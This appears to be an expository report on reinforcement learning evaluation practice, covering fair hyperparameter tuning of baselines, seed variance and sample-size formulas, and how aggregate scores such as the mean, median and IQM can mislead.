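They tested the result on 25 held-out tasks, split into five groups of five, and built the defaults for each group without using its tasks. The six methods were behaviour cloning, BCQ, CQL, DT, IQL and ReBRAC.

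| Setting used | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults of the d3rlpy library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Defaults transferred from other tasks | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning on each task | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The transferred defaults recover half the gain from full tuning, by either measure, without any trials on the new task. They reach about 75% of the tuned IQM, close to the share that Kleuker and colleagues' best SAC variant kept when its hyperparameter setting came from other tasks.

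A paper that tunes its own method on each task but runs its baselines at library defaults could thus report an IQM twice that of an equally good baseline. This is the mixed comparison from earlier in the report, and here it adds 0.46 to the tuned method's lead.

To find out why the new defaults transfer, the team looked at each hyperparameter separately. On a held-out task, they took the best quarter of trials and marked the region that contains 80% of the good values. The transferred default fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 33% to 63% for the library's defaults and 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range. For some methods, then, the library's value was less likely to be good than a random draw.

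The transferred defaults take the median of each hyperparameter separately, which can produce a combination that no successful run used. If high learning rates work only with large networks and low ones only with small networks, the median learning rate and median network size may work poorly together. The results suggest that this does little harm on average, but it may explain part of the gap between 0.70 and 0.93. The held-out tasks may also share robots with the tasks used to set the defaults, because Omi and colleagues elsewhere use "environment" to mean a single dataset. If they do so here, Hopper's expert dataset could help set the defaults for Hopper's medium dataset, and a user with an unfamiliar robot would probably see a smaller gain.

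### Which datasets are in the comparison

Even after all this tuning, the winner depended on the datasets. ACT came first over all 57 continuous-control datasets, but BCQ led on the point mazes, DT on the robot-hand tasks and IQL, by IQM, on the MuJoCo robots. IQL's lead means very little, because seven other methods had an IQM between 1.017 and 1.035, with confidence intervals wider than the differences between them.

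Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 datasets at each of four sizes and counted how often a method other than ACT ranked first on both IQM and optimality gap.

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the disagreement rate was about 10%. The paper that introduced DT evaluated it on 12 continuous-control datasets. The subsets come from the same 57 datasets as the full ranking, so disagreement has to fall to zero as the subsets grow to include all 57. Two benchmarks with no datasets in common could disagree more often.

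Someone who chooses the subset deliberately can pick one that favors a particular method. Among the 8,000 random subsets, the team found one with 12 datasets on which ACT wins by a margin, one with 10 on which DT wins, and one with 12 on which BCQ wins. Each is about as large as the benchmarks in published papers, and a reader could not tell from the table that someone had searched for it.

How a dataset was produced also matters. Omi and colleagues split the 57 datasets by the source of the behaviour in them: humans, hand-written controllers, policies trained by reinforcement learning, cloned policies, and a mixture of planners and trained policies. Rankings from two different sources agreed with an average τ of about 0.17, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. Both figures are low partly because four of the five groups have only four to eight datasets, but a ranking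 from one source is a poor predictor of the ranking from another.

Some of this variation is predictable. The team trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to recommend three methods based on features of the dataset, such as the source of the data and the length of its episodes. On robots and mazes left out of its training, the three recommendations included the winning method for 63% of datasets, compared with 47% when always recommending the three best methods overall.

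### Settings that fit their seeds

More tuning is not always better, because a search can overfit to the seeds it uses. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) studied this in online reinforcement learning in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They first varied 8 hyperparameters of DQN, 7 of SAC and 11 of PPO on small control problems, grid worlds and three simulated robots, with five seeds each. Nearly all of the hyperparameters mattered. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

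Then they tuned PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum with automatic tools, using a budget of ten full training runs. One tool was random search. Another, DEHB, creates new settings from good ones and tests many of them in short runs, giving only the promising ones full-length training. A third, PB2, trains several agents in parallel and changes their hyperparameters during training. After each search, Eimer and colleagues retrained the best setting on seeds that the search had not used.

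The table gives the results for PPO on Acrobot. The score is the number of steps needed to swing the arm up, so lower is better, and an attempt ends after at most 500 steps.

| Seeds per setting | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

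When random search tuned PPO on one seed, the chosen setting took 78 steps on that seed and 137 on new ones. If a paper reported tuning-seed scores for its own method and new-seed scores for a baseline, PPO could appear 59 steps better than an identical PPO baseline. For random search, the gap mostly disappears with more tuning seeds, as the selection-bias formula predicts.

DEHB's gap does not disappear, and luck is unlikely to explain it. Suppose each run either solves the task in about 80 steps or fails and takes 500. An average of 465 then means that about 8% of runs succeed. The chance that all five tuning seeds succeed is about four in a million, so even a search over thousands of settings would rarely find one that did this. Eimer and colleagues interpret the gap as overfitting to the tuning seeds. It could also arise because DEHB scores settings differently during the search than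 the final test does. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the tuning score is a poor measure of how well the setting performs.

On Pendulum, PB2 had the largest gap, scoring 78 on its single tuning seed and 841 on new seeds (lower is better). With five tuning seeds, all three tools chose settings for Pendulum that did much worse on new seeds than the settings they chose with three. Running each setting on more seeds also makes the search harder, and Eimer and colleagues found that test results generally got worse beyond three tuning seeds.

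### Automated search against grids

Most reinforcement learning papers that describe their tuning use grid search, which soon takes too much compute as hyperparameters are added. Eimer and colleagues tested whether automated tuning tools do better on harder tasks. They tuned PPO on three Brax robots, and IDAAC, a relative of PPO, on three ProcGen games. The tools had budgets of 16 or 64 runs, whereas IDAAC's developers had used 810.

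With 64 runs, DEHB had an average rank of 1.0 (1 is best) on both suites, against 1.3 for the hand-tuned settings. With 16 runs it was also slightly ahead. The margin is small and rests on six tasks, so the main finding is that DEHB matched the hand-tuned settings with about a twelfth of the compute. DEHB also searched separately on each task, so if the hand-tuned settings were meant for a whole suite, some of its advantage comes from per-task tuning.

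The other tools were less reliable. Random search ranked worse on Brax with 64 runs than with 16, which Eimer and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the tuning seeds. On the ProcGen game Bigfish, the setting PB2 chose did about five times worse on new seeds.

The team's summary of the work, *Hyperparameter Tuning in Reinforcement Learning is Easy, Actually*, argues that tuning is easy partly because the hyperparameters have no narrow regions of good performance. *ARLBench*, a larger follow-up that shares two of the summary's three authors, is less optimistic. Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) trained DQN, PPO and SAC with 256 settings each and ten seeds per setting, on between 8 and 21 tasks per algorithm, for a total of over 100,000 runs. On some tasks, neighbouring settings performed very differently. For DQN on the pole-balancing task, settings with high returns were right next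 to settings that almost failed.

This may explain why the more sophisticated tools had so little advantage. Becktepe and colleagues gave four of them 32 runs each, with three seeds per setting. SMAC, which fits a statistical model to past results to decide what to try next, was best on average because of its lead on DQN. No tool was clearly ahead on PPO, and random search did about as well as SMAC on SAC, though it usually does worse than such tools in ordinary supervised learning. So a group without special software can tune its baselines decently with random search, provided it retests the best setting on new seeds.

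ARLBench also reduces the compute such studies need. It used the results of the 256 settings to find small groups of tasks on which a setting's results predict its average rank over all tasks. Five tasks were enough for PPO, with a correlation of 0.95 with the full set of 21. Five tasks for DQN and four for SAC gave correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Together with faster code, these subsets cut the compute for evaluating one tuning tool from 8,163 GPU-hours to 937. They predict how different settings of one algorithm compare. JumpStart used random subsets to rank different algorithms, which often gave the wrong winner, and ARLBench does not show that five tasks would be enough for that purpose.

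### Separate seeds and equal budgets

Eimer and colleagues recommend a procedure that other areas of machine learning already follow, and they want it applied to the baselines as well as the new method:

1. Fix two separate sets of seeds, one for tuning and one for testing, before starting.
2. Choose the hyperparameters to search, their ranges, the search tool and the budget.
3. Tune on several of the tuning seeds.
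4. Train the winning setting on the test seeds and report only those scores.
5. Publish the seeds, the ranges, the budget and the settings found.

A paper that reuses published settings for a baseline should say where they came from. Those settings should also have been tuned with the same budget and search space as the other methods. If they weren't, Eimer and colleagues prefer tuning the baseline again.

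Using separate seeds for tuning and for reported results takes almost no effort. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs 200 tuning trials with seed numbers that start at 100,000, so they cannot overlap with the seeds for the reported curves. Li and Levine's retraining on 12 new seeds, described earlier, also keeps the two sets of seeds separate.

Equal tuning budgets are hard to define. JumpStart gave ACT and BCQ about 200 trials each, but it searched six hyperparameters for ACT and eleven for BCQ, so it covered BCQ's search space much more thinly. Kleuker and colleagues point out the same imbalance between SAC and its variants with extra networks. Giving each method trials in proportion to its number of hyperparameters would remove the imbalance, but it would also give complicated methods more computation. Equal GPU-hours would favour methods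 that train fast. A group can follow any of these rules and still help its own method, because it knows which hyperparameter ranges are worth searching for that method.

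## How much do results change when only the random seed changes?

Two groups can use the same algorithm, task, hyperparameters and tuning budget and still report different scores, because every training run depends on chance. Omi and colleagues found that hyperparameters usually affect scores more than seeds do. But seeds alone can reverse the ranking of two methods when each has only a few runs.

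### Where the randomness enters

Chance decides the initial weights, starting positions and exploratory actions, and also which batches of stored experience an algorithm learns from, as *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes.

Some randomness does not come from the seed. A graphics processor (GPU) can add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and because it rounds after each addition, the total can vary slightly.

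Small differences between runs can grow because an agent produces its own training data. Suppose two copies of a walking agent differ by a rounding error in one weight. They behave alike at first, but then one puts a foot slightly too far forward and falls, while the other stays up. From that episode on they learn from different experience, so the next update changes them in different ways, and their next episodes differ even more.

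*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) isolates the effect of hardware. One group of agents started from identical networks, used the same exploration seeds and trained in a deterministic environment, so only GPU rounding could make them differ. Their differences were tiny at first and grew during training. Sharing only the initial network did little to reduce the spread among agents.

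A simulator built for repeatability can remove the variation between runs that share a seed. On a hovering task in *GzDRL* (2026), a robot simulator, the learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs with different seeds spread widely. Exact repetition helps researchers find bugs, but five identical runs give no more information about an algorithm than one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does not require GPU runs to match bit for bit, as long as researchers measure the variance and their conclusions do not depend on one hidden seed.

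Runs can also differ because some of them fail altogether. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) trained one agent with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On the walker task, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those still had not improved after 1,000. The other runs had fairly similar results.

### Ten runs of one algorithm, split in two

In 2017 many papers compared methods using five runs or fewer, and some public code even included a search for the best seed. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeds alone could make a method look significantly better or worse. They trained TRPO (trust region policy optimization, the predecessor of PPO) ten times on HalfCheetah with its best setting, changing only the seed, then randomly split the runs into two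 groups of five and averaged each group.

The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups do not really differ. On Hopper the same test gave t = 2.22 and p = 0.18, which is not significant.

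The result became widely known through *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). Its t and p values for HalfCheetah are identical to those in the earlier paper, so both papers report the same experiment. It covers four algorithms: TRPO, DDPG, PPO and ACKTR. Most of its experiments use Hopper and HalfCheetah, and a comparison across tasks adds Walker2d and Swimmer. Later summaries sometimes get the algorithms and tasks wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, replaces ACKTR with TD3 and SAC and gives the number of tasks as six.

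The well-known t and p values are both averages of tests taken along the whole learning curve. A single test on two groups of five with t = −9.09 would give a p of about 0.00002. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the papers report only one. The experiment shows that a misleading split can happen, but not how often.

Henderson and colleagues also give an example of the uncertainty that a table of averages leaves out. On Walker2d, ACKTR had an average return of 2,285 and DDPG 1,582, a lead of 44%. They estimated the uncertainty in that lead with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing runs at random and measures how much the result varies. The 95% interval for the lead ran from −81% to +112%.

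### How often identical methods look different

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) opens by comparing two groups of runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah, with five seeds in each group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.031), with a bootstrap confidence interval of 259 to 1,564 points.

Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs that differ only in random seed. They collected 42 runs of DDPG and repeatedly compared two groups drawn from them at random. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in 5% of cases. With five runs per group, the bootstrap did so in about 10% of cases. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different amounts of scatter, did so in only slightly more than 5%. Colas and colleagues therefore prefer Welch's test and advise against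 the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

Even if a significance test's false positive rate is actually 5%, a paper that makes ten independent comparisons between equally good methods has a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

### How many runs a claim needs

The opposite error is to miss a real gain. Let σ be the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds, and Δ the true gain that a researcher hopes to detect. The average of n runs has standard deviation σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has standard deviation σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 of these units. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 units above it, so Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the number of seeds per method:

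n ≈ 2σ²(z_α/2 + z_β)² / Δ²

Here z_α/2 = 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and z_β = 0.84 sets the chance of missing a real gain. The table gives n for three values of σ.

| True gain Δ | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 44 | 175 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 99 | 393 |

The middle column comes from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on a small budget, where σ was about 0.05. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many seeds. The formula also gives the smallest gain that a given number of runs can reliably detect. With five runs per method, that gain is about 1.8σ, or 0.09 when σ is 0.05.

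The σ in the formula is the spread between independent runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of a single run, or the sampling error of a small test set, because neither measures how much a new seed would change the result.

Estimating σ takes runs too. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that adds noise to the actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. After five runs each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with p = 0.1. They calculated that a comparison with five runs each had a 51% chance of missing a gap of that size, and one with ten runs each a 19% chance. With ten runs each, the gap was significant at p = 0.0037. But an estimate of σ from five runs is rough and, on average, too low. In one of their simulations the correct number of seeds was 17, but when the estimate of σ was 40% too low, the formula gave only seven. They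 recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more final runs than the formula gives.

A researcher can also make σ smaller. In one of Verma's comparisons, a compressed version of the model had about a third of the uncompressed model's σ, which cut the number of seeds required from 56 to six or seven.

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which fails when scores have two peaks because some runs succeed and others collapse. PPO on the pendulum task is an example, with about 30% of Tanaka and Mahmood's runs failing. With a few runs per method, the average then depends mostly on how many runs happen to fail. Colas and colleagues suspect that the two-peaked scores of their DDPG runs raised the false alarm rate of Welch's test.

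For such a method it makes more sense to compare failure rates, but detecting a drop from 30% to 15% with the same error rates as above takes about 118 runs per method.

### Twenty seeds on eight tasks

Fast simulators now let researchers measure the effect of seeds directly. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. The simulation runs on a GPU, and PPO finishes 500 million steps on one task in 13 minutes. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, then computed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the mean score, averaged over the tasks.

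| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training, and their order was unclear. Adding seeds beyond five helped little, but five is still not enough, because an interval of ±22% is too wide to settle a claim of a 10% improvement. The noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so going from two seeds to five reduces it by 37%. The intervals in the table narrow by more than that, probably mostly because an interval has to be very wide when two runs are the only evidence of the spread.

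The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the two easiest navigation tasks and about 30% on three harder ones. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

An interval from three seeds can be narrow by chance. On two of the eight tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, and someone who stopped at three would have seen no sign of a problem.

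### Seeds in language-model training

People also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes answers, a program checks them, and correct answers earn a reward. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each one against the group's average.

*WinDOM* (2026) trains a model to locate items on a screen. Training starts from an existing model, so the initial weights are the same in every run. The seed controlled which 8,000 training prompts a run used, their order, and the random sampling of the model's answers. Across three runs of the best configuration, accuracy varied by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of three tests.

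Other studies of GRPO also find a small spread across seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), plain GRPO averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and a modified version averaged 50.6%, with standard deviations of about 0.5 points across three seeds. By the formula, one run per method is enough to detect a gain that large when σ is that small, but more than 80 would be needed with Verma's σ of 5 points.

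Scores averaged over several benchmarks can vary less between runs than scores on a single benchmark. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% over six tests, but ranged from 24.2% to 26.5% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a short mathematics competition. Scores can also vary more on smaller test sets. *SD-Search* (2026) reports results for models that answer questions using a search engine, each trained with five seeds. The standard deviation was at most 0.010 on test sets with more than 3,000 questions and up to 0.028 on one with 125.

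Whether a different seed changes which method wins can depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) uses AIME problems to compare GRPO with a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. The second and third columns give the variant's lead over GRPO in percentage points.

| Seed | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
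| 42 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The variant wins with every seed when given 256 tries, but on a single try the winner changes with the seed. The paper's main experiment uses seed 42, which gives the variant its largest lead on both measures, so a reader who saw only that run would think the variant was better on both.

The spread was much larger for a model that learned to operate websites. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that looks at screenshots and clicks or types. On a copy of a job site, the agent treated the filter for remote jobs as already switched on when it was not. The update meant to correct this combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a second model's corrections. After five repeats of the same update, the agent clicked the filter on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of new screens. An earlier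 draft of the paper had reported 0 out of 14 and concluded that training could not correct the error.

Sahu and Pandey collected three batches of training data for each of three tasks and trained with eight seeds on each batch. The training seed accounted for at most about 10% of the variance on any task. On the job-site task, the choice of batch accounted for 48%, so repeating a run on the same data would miss the largest source of variance. Much of the rest was variation between runs that neither the seed nor the batch explained. Variance that a paper attributes to the seed can therefore come partly from other sources.

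With ten runs, the scores on this task appeared to form two groups, about 40% of them near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. Hardly any run scores near the mean of about 0.52. Three runs would all fall into the same group 28% of the time, and the spread would then look tiny. If two identical methods had three runs each, there would be about a 3% chance that all of one method's runs scored high and all of the other's scored low, producing a gap of about 0.7 with almost no visible scatter. A statistical test for more than one peak gave p = 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten, so the evidence for two groups is still only suggestive.

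Sahu and Pandey also calculated that with σ around 0.3, a true improvement of 7.7 points, the kind of gain that papers on such agents report, would appear as a loss in 33% to 44% of single-run measurements. They did not rerun the published experiments, whose variance may be much lower. Across these language-model studies, σ ranges from about 0.005 to 0.3, so the number of seeds needed to detect the same gain differs by a factor of several thousand, and a rule such as "always use five seeds" cannot suit all of them.

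### Why more seeds do not repair unequal tuning

Running more seeds reduces only the error that comes from random variation between runs. If one method was tuned for each task and the other used fixed hyperparameters, more seeds make each method's average score more precise, but the comparison still includes the effect of the different tuning.

In the invented example from earlier, method A leads method B by 0.100 when only A gets per-task tuning. Suppose σ is 0.05 on each of the three tasks. With five runs per task, the standard error of the lead is 0.05 × √(2/15), or 0.018, so the lead is 5.5 standard errors above zero. With 100 runs per task, it is 24 above. But A's lead is 0.067 if both methods get per-task tuning, and −0.167 if both use a fixed setting. More runs make the estimate of 0.100 more precise but don't move it towards either of these numbers.

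Tomilin and colleagues show how much one hyperparameter can matter. PPO's clip range limits how far an update can move the policy. On a task in which the agent pushes a block to a goal, lowering the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three PPO-based methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them. Running more seeds at a clip range of 0.3 would only have given a more precise measurement of the lower scores. The new ranking is fair only if FOCOPS gets the same amount of tuning on that task.

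## Why can an average over tasks mislead?

Suppose a method scores 0.5 on nine tasks and 20 on a tenth, where 1 is human level. Its mean is (9 × 0.5 + 20) / 10 = 2.45 and its median is 0.5. The mean is more than twice human level, but the method scores half of human level on nine of the tasks. Now suppose that per-task tuning lifts the tenth score to 30. The mean rises to 3.45, a gain of 41%, though the other nine scores stay the same.

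A single game can greatly raise a published average. When Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed results on the full Atari benchmark, they found that two methods, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. With 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean, as much as taking 50 other games from random play to human level.

The smaller Atari 100k benchmark has the same problem. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) lists the average scores of four agents that learn a model of the game, including DreamerV3. The mean over the 26 games is 1.10, but the agents beat the human on only ten games. Boxing (6.35) and Krull (5.33) account for 41% of the total, and the weaker half of the games averages 0.19. A later agent, DIAMOND, raised the mean to 1.46, the best at the time, but did worse than every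 baseline on that weaker half.

### What per-task tuning adds to the average

The gap between the per-task score and the fixed-setting score is itself an average over tasks:

P − F = (1/M) × Σₘ [maxₕ s(h, m) − s(h*, m)]

Here h* is the best fixed setting, and each bracket is the gain from tuning on one task. When s comes from a few noisy runs, the gain includes both real improvement and selection bias, and both vary from task to task. The real improvement is large on tasks that the fixed setting suits badly, while the bias is large on tasks where scores vary widely between runs. Human-normalised scores tend to vary most on games where agents score many times higher than the human.

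Under the earlier model of 48 equally good settings with three runs each, the best average on each of the ten tasks overstates the true score by about 1.29 times the standard deviation across runs. If that standard deviation is 0.05 on the nine ordinary tasks and 3 on the tenth, the overstatement is 0.06 on each ordinary task and 3.9 on the tenth. The mean over tasks rises by about 0.45, and 87% of that comes from luck on the tenth task. A reader who sees only the two means would credit the method with an 18% improvement.

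### How the normaliser weights the tasks

Dividing by (reference − random) gives tasks with low reference scores more weight in the average. In the table below, a random policy scores 0 on both tasks, and only the reference scores change while the raw returns of two hyperparameter settings stay the same.

| | Raw return, task 1 | Raw return, task 2 | Mean with references 50 and 1,000 | Mean with references 100 and 500 |
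|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting X | 60 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Setting Y | 30 | 500 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

X is the best fixed setting under the first pair of references, and Y is the best under the second. Per-task tuning picks X for task 1 and Y for task 2 under either pair, because rescaling a task's scores cannot change how the settings rank on that task. The score with per-task tuning still falls from 0.85 to 0.80, and the measured sensitivity rises from 0.10 to 0.15.

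Jordan and colleagues point out that the same thing happens between methods. If a paper divides each score by another algorithm's score and takes the arithmetic mean, changing that algorithm can change the ranking. A geometric mean avoids this because the references cancel out. In the example, it gives X 0.60 and Y 0.55 under both pairs. But the geometric mean fails when a score is zero or negative, and Lim and colleagues note that normalised Atari scores go as low as −0.08.

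Averaging raw returns can mislead because HalfCheetah's returns are much larger than Swimmer's and would dominate the average. After rescaling returns by percentiles, Adkins and colleagues found that the best fixed PPO setting for the two robots was in the top quarter on both.

Papers using ProcGen often divided each game's score by PPO's. Agarwal and colleagues found that this produces a few very large scores, which dominate the mean. They recommend rescaling between each game's estimated minimum and maximum score, so that no game's rescaled score can exceed 1.

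Jordan and colleagues replace each score with the share of reference runs that did worse, which avoids assuming that equal gains in score are equally hard to achieve. They set the weights in the average with a two-player game, in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the task and the reference algorithm that make it look worst. This is meant to keep a method from scoring well just because the suite contains many near-copies of a task it does well on. However, a method's score then depends on which other algorithms are in the study.

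### The Atari 100k case study

Agarwal and colleagues chose Atari 100k because papers using it compared medians, usually from three or five runs, without a measure of uncertainty. They retrained five methods built on Rainbow, namely DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR. To imitate a paper with N runs, they drew N of the 100 stored runs for each game, computed the median over the 26 games, and repeated this 100,000 times.

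The simulated medians varied so much that the published order was unreliable. OTR's published median was above DER's, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be the better method. The median was also biased. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the one with 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over DrQ under standard evaluation settings. The bias arises because noise changes which games fall in the middle of the ordering. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm.

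Agarwal and colleagues also tested how many runs it takes to detect a real improvement by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores they had inflated by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they needed about 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% improvement. Few groups have enough GPU time for that, and the case study took between 2,400 and 3,600 GPU days. The team therefore looked for tools that get more information from a handful of runs.

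### Four tools for a handful of runs

The stratified bootstrap puts an interval around an aggregate score:

1. For each task separately, draw N runs at random from that task's N runs, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the mean, median or IQM from the resampled scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000).
4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

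Suppose two tasks have three runs each, scoring 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on the first and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on the second. The mean is 0.80. One resample might contain 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 from the first task and 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 from the second, with a mean of 0.78. Drawing runs separately within each task gives both tasks equal weight in every resample. In a check against 200 real runs of DER, confidence intervals from such resamples were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. An interval for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs.

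These intervals estimate how results would vary with new seeds on the same games. Resampling the games as well gives much wider intervals, which estimate how the method might do on a different set of games.

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores. For every threshold τ, it plots the fraction of all runs, across all tasks, that score above τ. In the ten-task example with one run per task, the curve is at 1 until τ reaches 0.5, then stays at 0.1 until τ = 20. Tuning extends the 0.1 section to τ = 30, so only the far tail of the curve moves. If no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean, here 0.5 × 1 + 19.5 × 0.1 = 2.45 before tuning. With M tasks and N runs per task, one extreme run can shift the curve by at most 1/(M × N) at any threshold.

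The performance profiles of two algorithms often cross. On the full Atari benchmark, more runs of IQN (a relative of DQN) than of Rainbow score above any threshold of 2 or higher, but fewer score above lower thresholds. Ranking the two by a single number is therefore arbitrary. Lim and colleagues add that a plot with a long axis emphasizes the highest scores and leaves little space for the games below human level.

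In the ten-task example, tuning leaves both the median and the IQM, the mean of the middle half of all runs, at 0.5. But a method can score zero on nearly half its tasks without changing its median, while its IQM drops sharply. The IQM also depends less on the number of runs. Between three and 100 runs, SPR's expected median moved by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

The probability of improvement estimates how often method X beats method Y on a randomly chosen task. The score for each task is the average over all pairings of a run of X with a run of Y, where a win for X counts as 1 and a tie as ½. These scores are then averaged over tasks. In the ten-task example, the tuned method ties with its untuned version on nine tasks and wins on one, which gives 0.55. The size of a win doesn't affect the score, so a method that is 1% better on every task scores the same as one that is twice as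 good. On ProcGen, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, despite a published claim that it improved on PLR. Several other published improvements had a probability of improvement of 50–70%.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports an interquartile mean (IQM) 34% higher than that of a scaled-up version of BBF, an existing Atari agent. It also includes a performance profile and reports that its agent beats the scaled-up BBF on 19 of 26 games and the original BBF on 15. The win counts are useful beside the IQM because they show how widely the gain is spread across games.

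### What the interquartile mean throws away

The IQM ignores the worst quarter of the runs, which is where a method's failures are. In Lim and colleagues' averages for the 26 Atari games, doubling an agent's score on each of the six hardest games would not change an IQM over the 26 numbers. The plain mean would rise only from 1.10 to 1.11, because the scores on those games are so small.

Trimming can also change a ranking. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, compare ways for an agent to choose where to explore. One variant of their method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median in coverage, the share of the environment the agent reaches. It collapsed on some seeds in the two hardest mazes, and the IQM drops those runs. Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to use the IQM to summarise typical performance. *R2R2* argues instead that the IQM masks the baselines' instability. Its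 new method prevents collapses, so its lead over the baselines is wider by the mean than by the IQM. The two papers differ on whether to treat a collapse as an accident or as part of what the method does.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes between trimming extreme scores across tasks and trimming them within a task. Trimming across tasks can help, because some games are trivial and others nearly impossible, and neither kind separates the methods. Within a task, the trimmed runs are often the interesting ones. Some DQN agents flew off into space on Lunar Lander, and others learned to jump straight into the cliff on Cliff World. On Puddle World only about 5% of DQN runs failed badly, so ten runs would include no failure about 60% of the time. A reader can't tell from the interquartile mean (IQM) alone whether it left out hard games or failed runs.

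The choice of summary statistic also affects which hyperparameters look best. For DQN on Cartpole, Patterson and colleagues note that a researcher who mainly wants to avoid catastrophic failures should prefer a different learning rate from one who wants the best mean performance.

The benchmark *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, September 2026) compares six methods that train one agent to follow many instructions, such as visiting several places in order while avoiding others. It returns to the arithmetic mean so that failures on hard instructions still count. This works well for its main measure, the success rate, which cannot exceed 1, so no single instruction can dominate the average. For instructions without an end, it counts how many times the agent completes a cycle. These counts have no fixed ceiling, so an instruction that allows many cycles could dominate the mean, as Boxing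 does.

On Atari, each run trains a new policy for one game, so runs on two games are independent. In JAXOLOTL, each run trains one policy, which attempts every instruction, and a policy that trained badly tends to do badly on many of them. Ten policies tested on 20 instructions give 200 scores but only ten independent results. If a policy's scores on any two instructions had a correlation of 0.5, the correct confidence interval would be √(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 3.2, times as wide as one that treats all 200 scores as independent. Jackermeier and colleagues therefore average each policy's scores first and compute the interval from the ten averages. A bootstrap that resampled each instruction separately would miss the correlation.

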